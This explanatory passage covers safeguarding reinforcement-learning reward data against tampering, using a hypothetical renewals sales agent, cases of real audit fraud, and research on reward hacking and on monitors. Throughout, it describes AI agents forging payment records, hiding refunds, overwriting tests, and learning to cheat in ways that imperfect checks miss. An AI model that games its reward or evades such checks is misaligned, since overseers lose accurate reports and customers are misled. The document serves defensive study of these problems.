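The script matches the reward table to the settlement file by renewal number, transaction number and amount, and uses each line only once. The lines that don't match might look like this:

| Renewal | Reward table | Settlement file | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-0501 | Paid on 3 August | Paid on 4 August | Different time zones |
| R-0502 | Paid, no refund | Paid, then refunded | Missing refund |
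| R-0503 | Two payments | One payment | Notice delivered twice |
| R-0504 | Paid $120.00 | Paid $119.62 | Currency conversion |
| R-0505 | Paid | Nothing | Invented payment or wrong renewal number |
| R-0506 | Not paid | Paid | Lost payment notice |

Timing differences are usually harmless, and the script can allow a payment three days to appear. Without a deadline, anyone could claim that an invented payment was still in transit. The 30-day wait helps because a genuine payment should have settled long before the reward job runs. But a refund that the customer requests on day 29 may not appear until day 31, so the company should go by the date of the request and run the final match a few days after the window closes.

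The script also has to match refunds separately, since the payment for R-0502 agrees in both records. It has to do the same for chargebacks, which are payments that a customer's bank reverses after a dispute. A chargeback can arrive months later, so the company should keep matching renewals after the agent has trained on them.

If two rows have the same transaction number, the processor probably sent one notice twice, and the script should drop the copy. But if one renewal has two transaction numbers, the company has charged the customer twice and owes a refund. That refund shouldn't take away the agent's reward, and it doesn't under the rule that adds up the amounts, because two payments minus one refund still equal the price.

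A tolerance is the largest difference the script accepts without explanation. A tolerance of fifty cents per payment would cover currency conversion and rounding. A tolerance on the daily total is much riskier. If the company ignored differences of up to 1%, or $960 on payments of $96,000, an agent could invent eight payments a day and raise its average reward from 0.76 to 0.768. The number of payments should therefore match exactly, even if the amounts differ slightly.

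A person needs to investigate the remaining items. R-0505 earned a reward but has no payment, which could be a forgery or a mistyped renewal number. R-0506 is less suspicious because the agent missed out on a reward, but it is still worth investigating, since an event collector that loses payment notices may also be losing refund notices.

### How many records to check by hand

A script can match all 30,000 of a month's renewals. Sampling matters for slower checks, such as asking customers whether they really renewed. If a fraction $f$ of the records are forgeries, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one follows the same formula as an agent's chance of stumbling on a shortcut in repeated attempts:

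$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

| Records checked | If 1% are forgeries | If 0.1% are forgeries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 2,995 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If a fraction $f$ of the records is forged, it takes about $3/f$ checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. At the lower rate, the month contains only 30 forgeries, so the company would have to check about a tenth of all its records. It can do fewer checks by sampling only renewals that earned a reward, because an agent has no reason to invent failures. The 30 forgeries are then among about 22,800 records, and roughly 2,280 checks are enough.

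The formula assumes that the agent can't predict the sample and that a check always exposes a forgery. If customers give a usable answer only half the time, the company needs twice as many checks. After 300 checks that find no forgeries, the company can be fairly confident that the forgery rate is below about 1%, but that still allows nearly 300 forgeries a month.

### Two records with one cause

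Suppose each of two records is false 5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are false in $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, of cases. Now add a 2% chance of some shared cause that makes both false at once. The probability becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05^2 = 0.02245,$$

or about 2.2%, nine times as high. Adding more records barely helps:

| Number of records | All false, unrelated errors | All false, with a 2% shared cause |
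| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 2.0006% |

The renewals company might have a reward table, a sales dashboard and a monthly finance report that all show the same payment. If all three take their data from the event collector, one false notice will make all three wrong. A single file directly from the processor would be a better check than a dozen such reports, because it doesn't pass through the collector.

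If a learning agent's own behaviour can trigger the shared cause, training on the false successes will make that behaviour more common, so the 2% may rise. The 5% for each record may also rise, but unrelated errors would still have to coincide for a false success to pass the comparison.

### When extra observations reveal the true reward

Before his work on reward tampering, Everitt had studied when an agent can recover the truth from unreliable rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, write $\dot R(s)$ for the true reward of a state $s$ and $\hat R(s)$ for the reward the agent observes there. A corruption function $C_s$ turns one into the other:

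$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, the corruption function $C_s$ maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no agent can reliably do well if any kind of corruption is possible. Every world has a counterpart in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function undoes the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. If it earns total true reward $G$ over $t$ steps in one world, it earns $t-G$ in the other. Zhao makes a similar argument about logs, in which two different histories leave the same records.

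Knowing that corruption is rare isn't enough to prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that allows for corruption and aims for the true reward loses nearly all the reward it could have earned. In an ordinary learning problem, the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence that could contradict a high reward observed in a corrupt state.

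Their positive result applies when the agent can observe one state's reward from another. They assume that at most $q$ observing states are corrupt, and that every other state gives either the correct reward or no observation. Designers may also have secured some states against corruption. An agent that can travel between all the states can then learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one secured state, or from more than $2q$ states.

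A majority vote explains the second condition. With $q = 1$ and three observers, at most one is wrong, so the other two agree on the truth. Two observers are enough if they agree, because a false answer would require both to be corrupt, but if they disagree, the agent can't tell which one to believe.

We can treat the company's records as these observers, although the theorem was not written for accounting. The number $q$ then counts corrupt records, even if they share a cause. If one false notice can corrupt the reward table, the dashboard and the finance report, $q$ is 3 and a majority vote needs seven records. A single record known to be safe is also enough. The theorem assumes that somebody knows which record is safe, and three large frauds succeeded because auditors were wrong about this.

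### Forged replies from real banks

Auditors often ask a bank to confirm a client's balance in writing. The Italian food company Parmalat defeated this check in 2003. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2003), Parmalat's subsidiary Bonlat claimed to hold €3.95 billion at Bank of America in New York, and Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged confirmation to certify its accounts. The CFO's *Parmalat* reports that Italian prosecutors confirmed the forgers had used a scanner.

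The forged document was dated 6 March 2003. *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reports that it was not exposed until 17 December, when Bank of America told the auditor Grant Thornton that Bonlat had no account there. Eight days earlier, a senior Parmalat executive had told a potential investor that the cash didn't exist.

The fraud at Peregrine Financial, an American futures broker, shows that a forger can intercept a request for confirmation as well as the reply. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, took more than $215 million of customers' money. The *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, describes how he rented a post office box to receive mail meant for U.S. Bank and made false bank statements with Photoshop and inkjet printers. The firm's outside accountant let Peregrine's staff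 prepare the confirmation request and name the recipient, so she posted it to Wasendorf's box. The CFTC (2013) later barred her permanently from practising before it.

*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012), by the head of the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, lists the forged records, which include bank statements, deposit tickets and printouts of online balances. Peregrine also produced daily and monthly reconciliations, which were false because they relied on the forged bank records. Its books could match those records perfectly because Wasendorf controlled both.

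According to the CFTC, the NFA did receive one accurate reply. In May 2011, a bank employee returned the NFA's form with the true balance of $7.1 million and gave a copy to Wasendorf, who altered it to show $218,650,550 and sent it to the NFA. If this account is right, the regulator had the true figure 14 months before the fraud came out. The renewals company should treat two conflicting versions of a settlement file as a warning, rather than just load the later one.

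The scheme collapsed in July 2012 after the NFA switched to electronic confirmations. Wasendorf authorized Peregrine's participation on a Sunday and attempted suicide the next day. Peregrine had reported about $380 million in customer funds, with just over half at U.S. Bank. On a call with the NFA, the bank's manager said the actual balance was about $5 million. Roth then proposed that regators get view-only access to brokers' bank accounts and automatically compare the balances with the brokers' daily reports. The comparison would allow for pending deposits and withdrawals but raise an immediate alert for any material difference.

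The €1.9 billion missing from the German payments company Wirecard was supposedly in escrow accounts managed by a trustee. Wirecard said the money had been at OCBC Bank in Singapore before moving to the Philippines in 2019. Fortune (2020) reports that the auditor EY saw statements from the Philippine accounts, but OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever held an escrow account with the bank. The NZ Herald reports that the accounting firm KPMG, in a special audit, never received bank statements for about €1 billion and couldn't judge whether the bank confirmations were reliable.

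Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* (2020) reports that in June 2020 EY asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands to investigate documents that placed more than €800 million there. PYMNTS's *Philippines Central Bank Says Wirecard Deposits Never Made* reports that a second bank, BDO, said its supposed confirmation carried forged signatures. Wirecard announced on 22 June that the money was missing.

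All these forgeries appeared to come from a bank but reached the auditor by a route the bank didn't control. The renewals company would have the same weakness if its accountant received the settlement file from the event collector, or from a folder the agent could edit. A settlement file is only text, so an AI agent could forge one without a scanner.

### What AS 2310 now requires

The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, has since tightened its rules on confirmation. The PCAOB adopted the new standard in September 2023, and it applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) requires auditors to choose what to confirm, send the requests themselves and receive the replies directly. For cash held by third parties, auditors must now either obtain confirmation or look directly at the bank's own information. Several of its provisions carry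 over to renewals:

| AS 2310 | Equivalent for the renewals company |
| --- | --- |
| Send requests directly to a knowledgeable outsider, at an address the auditor has checked | The accountant downloads the settlement file with a separate login, at an address taken from the contract |
| If a reply goes to anyone else, ask the sender to send it again | The accountant rejects copies from the event collector or the agent |
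| Don't use an intermediary whose controls the audited company can override | The file doesn't pass through software that the agent can change |
| Consider whether the outsider has reasons to give a false answer | A reseller that earns commission on renewals can't be the only one to confirm them |

The standard is also useful for customer surveys. An email that asks customers to reply only if they did not renew is what auditors call a negative confirmation. Silence could mean that the customer agrees or never opened the email, so the PCAOB doesn't accept negative confirmations alone as sufficient evidence. It also notes that a blank form, on which the respondent fills in the amount, may give more reliable evidence than one that asks the respondent to confirm a stated figure. The company should ask "What did you pay?" instead of "Did you pay $120?", although fewer people may answer.

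These rules would have prohibited letting Wasendorf choose where the request went. They are less certain to stop a fraud like Wirecard's, where the company claimed that a trustee held the money, because a dishonest third party can give a false answer even when the auditor follows the correct procedure. The first audits under the standard are too recent to show how many forgeries it prevents.

### When every check has been fooled

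An agent might also corrupt the outside source itself. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a language model's internal workings could reveal that several measurements were all false in the same way. For one of its four datasets, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. In each story, an auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories, the AI system plans to build a fake bank website and invent the transactions instead of earning the money.

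The researchers trained a smaller model to predict what the auditor would find. They then looked for patterns in its internal calculations that separated real profits from faked ones, without telling it which were which. On the stories, the best method learned to recognize cases where the auditor's checks disagreed, then looked for the same signs of tampering in cases where all the checks were positive. It did better than the simple alternatives but was still far from perfect. A classifier trained on the correct answers was almost perfect, so the model contained the information, but it was difficult to extract without those answers.

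Results varied across the other datasets. When the task was to spot faulty programs that passed all their tests, no method came close to a classifier trained on the correct answers. The paper gives conflicting results for a set of short programs that may remove a "diamond" from a "vault". According to the main text, no method came close to such a classifier, but according to a summary table, four did.

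This work is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 supplied the stories and the auditor's findings, so no AI system faked a profit. The models studied also had at most 7 billion parameters. Later studies, such as *Hearsay*, use records of what agents really did. But the *Hearsay* comparison needed a ledger that the harness couldn't change, so it doesn't solve the problem Roger and colleagues posed.

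### Outcomes that no match can judge

Some outcomes leave no record outside the company. Suppose the company also has an agent that answers employees' questions and earns a reward when an employee marks an answer as helpful. No bank or supplier can confirm that the answer helped. A separate survey would create a second record, but from the same employee. The company could check whether the employee asks the question again within a week. Without such later evidence, the reward depends only on one person's click, and checking a larger sample of clicks won't show whether the answers helped.

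Even a three-way match does not catch reward gaming. Suppose the renewals agent learns not to mention a cheaper plan that would suit many customers better. Those customers accept the renewal on the website, pay $120, use the product and never ask for a refund, so all three records agree.

Extra observers don't help when the record is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The game counted the hits correctly, so uncorrupted copies of the score would all have matched. Their theorem about multiple observers requires uncorrupted observers to report the true reward, but a score counter reports only hits. Similarly, a payment settlement file shows that a customer paid, but not whether they would have chosen the cheaper plan.

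## Acting on a failed check before the model is trained

Reconciliation may show that the refund for R-0417 never reached the reward table. If the agent has already trained on that renewal, correcting the row won't undo the effect on the model.

### What a corrected record leaves behind

In the two-action sales policy, a reward of 1 raised an action's score by 0.012 and a reward of 0 lowered it by 0.038, so a hidden refund leaves the score 0.05 too high. Correcting the row later doesn't fix the score, because the training step used the reward once and kept only its effect. With only two scores, the company could subtract 0.05, but in a large model each update shifts billions of weights and later updates build on the result, so no simple subtraction removes one record's effect. The altered model also handles the next customers, so it helps produce the next batch of records.

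A small share of false successes in the training data can be enough to lead a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve arithmetic puzzles in which it could also cheat by rewriting the test. They kept every attempt that passed, a common way to filter such data, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were cheats. They trained other models to imitate these attempts, then put them through reinforcement learning in which they could still rewrite the test. Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated after the same training.

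The false successes in that experiment entered training through imitation, not through a reward, so the result applies to reward data only by analogy. It is still worrying that the models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, because a test of their behaviour at that point would have found nothing wrong.

### How many updates fit into an audit delay

The damage depends on how many times the model is updated before someone finds the false record. A company that trained on Cursor's five-hour cycle but reconciled its records every 30 days could make 144 updates affected by a false record before anyone noticed it.

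Suppose tampering starts in one session in 10,000 and each update raises its odds by 5%:

| Audit delay | Updates | Growth in the odds | Sessions with tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 4.8 | 1.3 times | 0.013% |
| One week | 34 | 5 times | 0.05% |
| 30 days | 144 | 1,125 times | 10% |

The 5% is a made-up figure, and real training is unlikely to be so steady. But a behavior that earns reward tends to compound, so auditing monthly can be far more than 30 times worse than auditing daily.

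The refund window causes a separate problem, because the company doesn't know the true reward for 30 days. If it updated the agent every five hours on finished renewals, the agent would learn from conversations held by a version 144 updates older. Jackson and colleagues try to keep Composer's data on-policy, meaning the model being trained is the one that produced it. They say older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Composer can train every five hours because its users usually respond within an hour.

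The renewals company would probably do better to update its agent about once a month, which also leaves time for checks. The drawback is that the agent would learn slowly. If it adopts a poor sales pitch on 1 August, it may use that pitch on more than 30,000 customers before the first finished outcomes can correct it. Rewarding each payment at once and deducting refunds later would speed up learning, but it would bring back the original problem, since the deduction would arrive after the model had learned from the payment.

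### A gate between the records and the training job

A gate is a set of checks that a batch of records must pass before the training job can read it. For the renewals company, it would work in this order:

1. Freeze the batch. The company selects renewals by a rule set in advance, such as every customer assigned in August, copies their records into locked storage and hashes the copy. Customers with no recorded outcome stay in the batch.
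2. Verify the log. A program outside the agent's reach recomputes the hashes and compares the log with the checkpoint that the accountant holds.
3. Reconcile. Once the payment processor declares its refund list complete, a script matches the frozen copy to the settlement file in both directions. It also compares the number of renewals with the number of customers assigned.
4. Hold the exceptions. Any renewal with an unexplained difference waits for a person to investigate it.
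5. Compute the rewards. A clean machine runs the approved reward code on the frozen copy.
6. Record what trained what. A log entry gives the hashes of the batch, the rewards and the reward code, the renewals on hold, the model versions before and after training, and the person who released the batch.

The company freezes the records first because a live database can change after it passes a check. If the company checked the records at noon and copied them at one o'clock, an agent with write access would have an hour to alter them. For the same reason, the training job should reject any reward file whose hash differs from the one in the log.

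A mismatch with the accountant's checkpoint should stop the whole batch, because whoever changed one entry may have changed others. An unmatched refund affects only one renewal, so the rest can go ahead. But hundreds of unmatched renewals may share a cause, so the company should set a limit beforehand, say 60 in a batch of 30,000, above which it holds the whole batch.

The company can't leave out the renewals on hold, because that could hide failures, as discarding Composer's broken tool calls did. Each exception needs a deadline, after which an unexplained success counts as a failure.

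Cursor tests every new version of Composer before deployment to make sure its performance hasn't dropped. Such a test is a useful last step but a poor substitute for checking the records, since an agent that hides refunds may still sell as well as before. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a method closer to what the company needs, in which an agent trains a copy of itself on a new experience and forecasts how the copy would behave before deciding whether to learn from the experience.

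At first the researchers compared the copy with the current agent, but the copy sometimes looked better only because it had trained for longer. A fair trial therefore needs two copies with equal training, one with the doubtful records and one without. Short forecasts could also favour the cheating policy, because the honest policy had to go through a period of low rewards before it reached high ones. The renewals company would make a similar mistake if it judged a trial copy by its first week of payments, before most refunds had been made.

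### Going back to an earlier model

Some false records will pass any gate. A chargeback may arrive months later, or an investigator may discover an account nobody knew about. The remedy then is to roll the model back to a version from before it trained on the false records.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main one. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday and began a full return to the previous version on Monday. The ratings were genuine, so the problem was a badly chosen reward and not tampering, but a model trained on tampered reward data would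 be repaired the same way.

OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the previous version. A company that finds a false record after several rounds of training needs to have kept more. Suppose the record was in the batch that turned version 4 of the renewals agent into version 5, and the accountant finds it when version 8 is in service. The company needs the log of which batch trained each version, so that it can identify version 5 as the first affected model. It needs the saved weights of version 4, along with the training program's internal settings if it wants to resume training from there. It also needs the locked payment and refund notices, so that it can recompute the batch's rewards correctly.

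Even accurate records from the affected versions are awkward to reuse, because they describe customers who dealt with a differently trained model. The company may have to collect new records. It should also trace what else came from versions 5 to 8, such as smaller models that learned from their transcripts, or notes the agent left for later sessions. Before retraining, it has to close the route used to hide the refund, or version 4 may learn the same habit again.

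A company has to keep saved versions for as long as its slowest check takes. If chargebacks can arrive for 120 days, a company that trains every five hours would accumulate 576 versions in that time. Keeping one a day reduces this to 120, but a rollback could then lose up to a day of sound training.

Not every error justifies going back. If the processor loses three refund notices at random, the effect on the model is probably too small to matter. If the agent's own behaviour caused the loss, even three cases are a serious warning, because training may already have made that behaviour more common.

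### Dropping, zeroing and penalizing caught episodes

When the gate catches a tampered episode (one session and its outcome) before training, the company must decide what the agent should learn from it. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.3, undetected tampering earns 1, and the check catches a share $d$ of all tampering.

If the company drops the episodes in which it detects tampering, the only tampered episodes left in training are the ones it missed, all of which earned a reward of 1. Each of these makes tampering more likely. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% removes four-fifths of them, but the rest still reinforce tampering, so dropping episodes works only if the company detects all tampering.

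If caught episodes score zero, tampering earns $1-d$ on average. That is 0.1 at 90% detection, which is worse than honest work, but 0.5 at 50% detection, which is better. With a penalty $p$ for each caught episode, the average falls to $(1-d) - dp$, and tampering earns less than honest work only if

$$p > \frac{0.7 - d}{d}.$$

The table measures each average against the 0.3 from honest work. A positive number means that training favours tampering:

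| Detection rate | Caught episodes dropped | Caught episodes score zero | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | +0.07 | −0.20 | None |
| 70% | +0.21 | 0 | Above 0 |
| 50% | +0.35 | +0.20 | Above 0.4 |
| 20% | +0.56 | +0.50 | Above 2.5 |

These calculations assume that tampering is still rare enough to leave the average reward near 0.3, and that it always works unless caught. They also assume that the check catches every kind of tampering equally often and never flags honest work, and that the agent chooses between honesty and tampering before it knows how honest work would turn out.

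The renewals agent may break that last assumption. When a customer has already asked for a refund, honest work earns 0 instead of the usual average, so scoring a caught episode at zero leaves the agent no worse off than an accurate record would. Hiding the refund then has a higher expected reward at any detection rate $d$ below 100%, unless caught episodes carry a penalty greater than $(1-d)/d$, which is 0.11 at 90% detection and 1 at 50%. Hard tasks cause a milder version of the same problem. If honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, tampering that averages 0.1 still earns more.

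Experiments broadly support the ranking. *Steering RL training* reports results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, that was trained on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. With a perfect check, penalties kept cheating at about 0%, while dropping the caught episodes left it at 0.9%. The arithmetic predicts no cheating in that second case. The model probably sometimes overwrote the tests and also solved the problem, and those episodes stayed in training and preserved the habit of overwriting.

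In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues generated answers under one prompt and trained a model to give them under another. The model's tendency to cheat could rise even though every outcome was labeled correctly. The set-up is unusual, but it shows that a transcript with an honest result can still contain parts that aren't worth learning.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, make a similar calculation for a task that pays 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. With a check that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3, cheating earns

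$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns a reward of roughly 1.25 after penalties for false alarms. Honest work therefore earns more reward than cheating, and training against simulated checks with random errors gave results consistent with this calculation. Penalties that were too light or too rare did not stop the cheating. With very heavy penalties, 40% of runs in one set-up collapsed into wrong answers.

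### False alarms

A false alarm takes reward away from honest work, so the penalty has to be larger to keep tampering unattractive. At 50% detection, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the average for tampering to 0.25, safely below 0.3. Now suppose the check also flags 10% of honest episodes. Honest work falls to

$$0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.22,$$

and tampering pays again. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.58.

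False alarms can also outnumber real cases. If 300 of a batch's 30,000 renewals involve tampering, a check with 90% detection and a 2% false-alarm rate flags 270 of them, along with 594 honest ones. Automatic penalties would mostly fall on honest sessions. False alarms may also follow a pattern. If foreign payments often fail to match because of currency conversion, the agent could learn to neglect foreign customers.

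*Steering RL training* found the same trade-off. When checks were less accurate, penalties suppressed more cheating than dropping did, but they also harmed the model's programming performance more. The renewals company should therefore hold a flagged renewal and penalize it only after someone confirms the tampering. Waiting for confirmation is slower, but the company is waiting for refunds anyway.

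### Checks kept out of the reward

A penalty may also select for tampering that escapes the check. For example, a check with a 50% detection rate might catch every deleted refund but none diverted through another account. The penalty would then make deletion unprofitable, while diversion would still earn 1. Wong and colleagues found that models trained against imperfect checks can keep cheating in ways those checks miss, as did Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

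Developers can keep some checks out of the reward and use them only to stop training and investigate. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* defends this approach with an example in which 10 of 100 models are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the others, so nine of each kind pass, and a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. According to the post, if developers instead trained their models to pass the test, a passing model's chance of being aligned would stay near 10%, because training would turn detectable failures into undetectable ones. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the example's numbers, the 10% is a guess about how training behaves.

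*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that reserving a test isn't always better than training on it. Training on a test may spoil it as a measurement but still produce more aligned models. If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the company would be better off than with the 50% in the example, even if the test results were no longer informative. Rejecting models is also expensive because only 18 of the 100 pass, so a developer should expect to train five or six before one does. Later attempts may also fail for the same reasons as earlier ones.

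For reward data, the company can use some checks that affect the reward and others that don't. The settlement file has to affect the reward because it shows whether the customer paid. The company could keep telephone calls to a random sample of customers out of the reward. If several of those customers say they never agreed to renew, the company stops training and looks for the cause, but it doesn't turn their answers into penalties. It also has to avoid retraining repeatedly until the calls look better, because that would select models by the results of the calls, although more weakly than training on them directly.

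Ward and colleagues propose a middle course. Their method adds two sets of weights to a model. Episodes that a check flags update only one set, which the developers delete before they deploy the model. The check affects where the model stores what it learns but doesn't change the reward for the target task. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, cheating fell almost to zero, including kinds the check couldn't detect. But the method often did worse than penalties on the target task, and the researchers have tried it in reinforcement learning only on short, single-turn tasks.

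### The pressure to let a batch through

A check is useful only if someone is willing to stop the process when it fails. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that before the GPT-4o update was released, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI released the update because of the good results and later called that a mistake. Willison considers OpenAI's decision to trust the numbers over the testers the biggest failure in the episode.

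The renewals company would face the same temptation if 70 renewals were still unexplained on the Friday before a planned release, when the limit is 60. A manager could raise the limit to 80, or mark ten renewals as "timing difference" without looking at them. Frequent false alarms make this easier, because staff who have cleared hundreds of harmless mismatches expect the next one to be harmless too.

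Stopping for a failed check delays training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold. That pause concerned the safety of the training environment, not false reward records, but it shows that a developer can stop for checks despite the delay. On Cursor's schedule, a two-week pause would mean 67 missed updates.

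The company can reduce the pressure by keeping the previous model in service while a batch waits, so that a failed check postpones an improvement but doesn't interrupt sales. The limit of 60 unexplained exceptions should be fixed before anyone sees the batch, and any change should apply only to later batches. A batch with 70 still unexplained at the deadline therefore waits. To make exceptions harder to hide, whoever clears one should attach the outside evidence that explains it, and the accountant should recheck a sample of those cleared.
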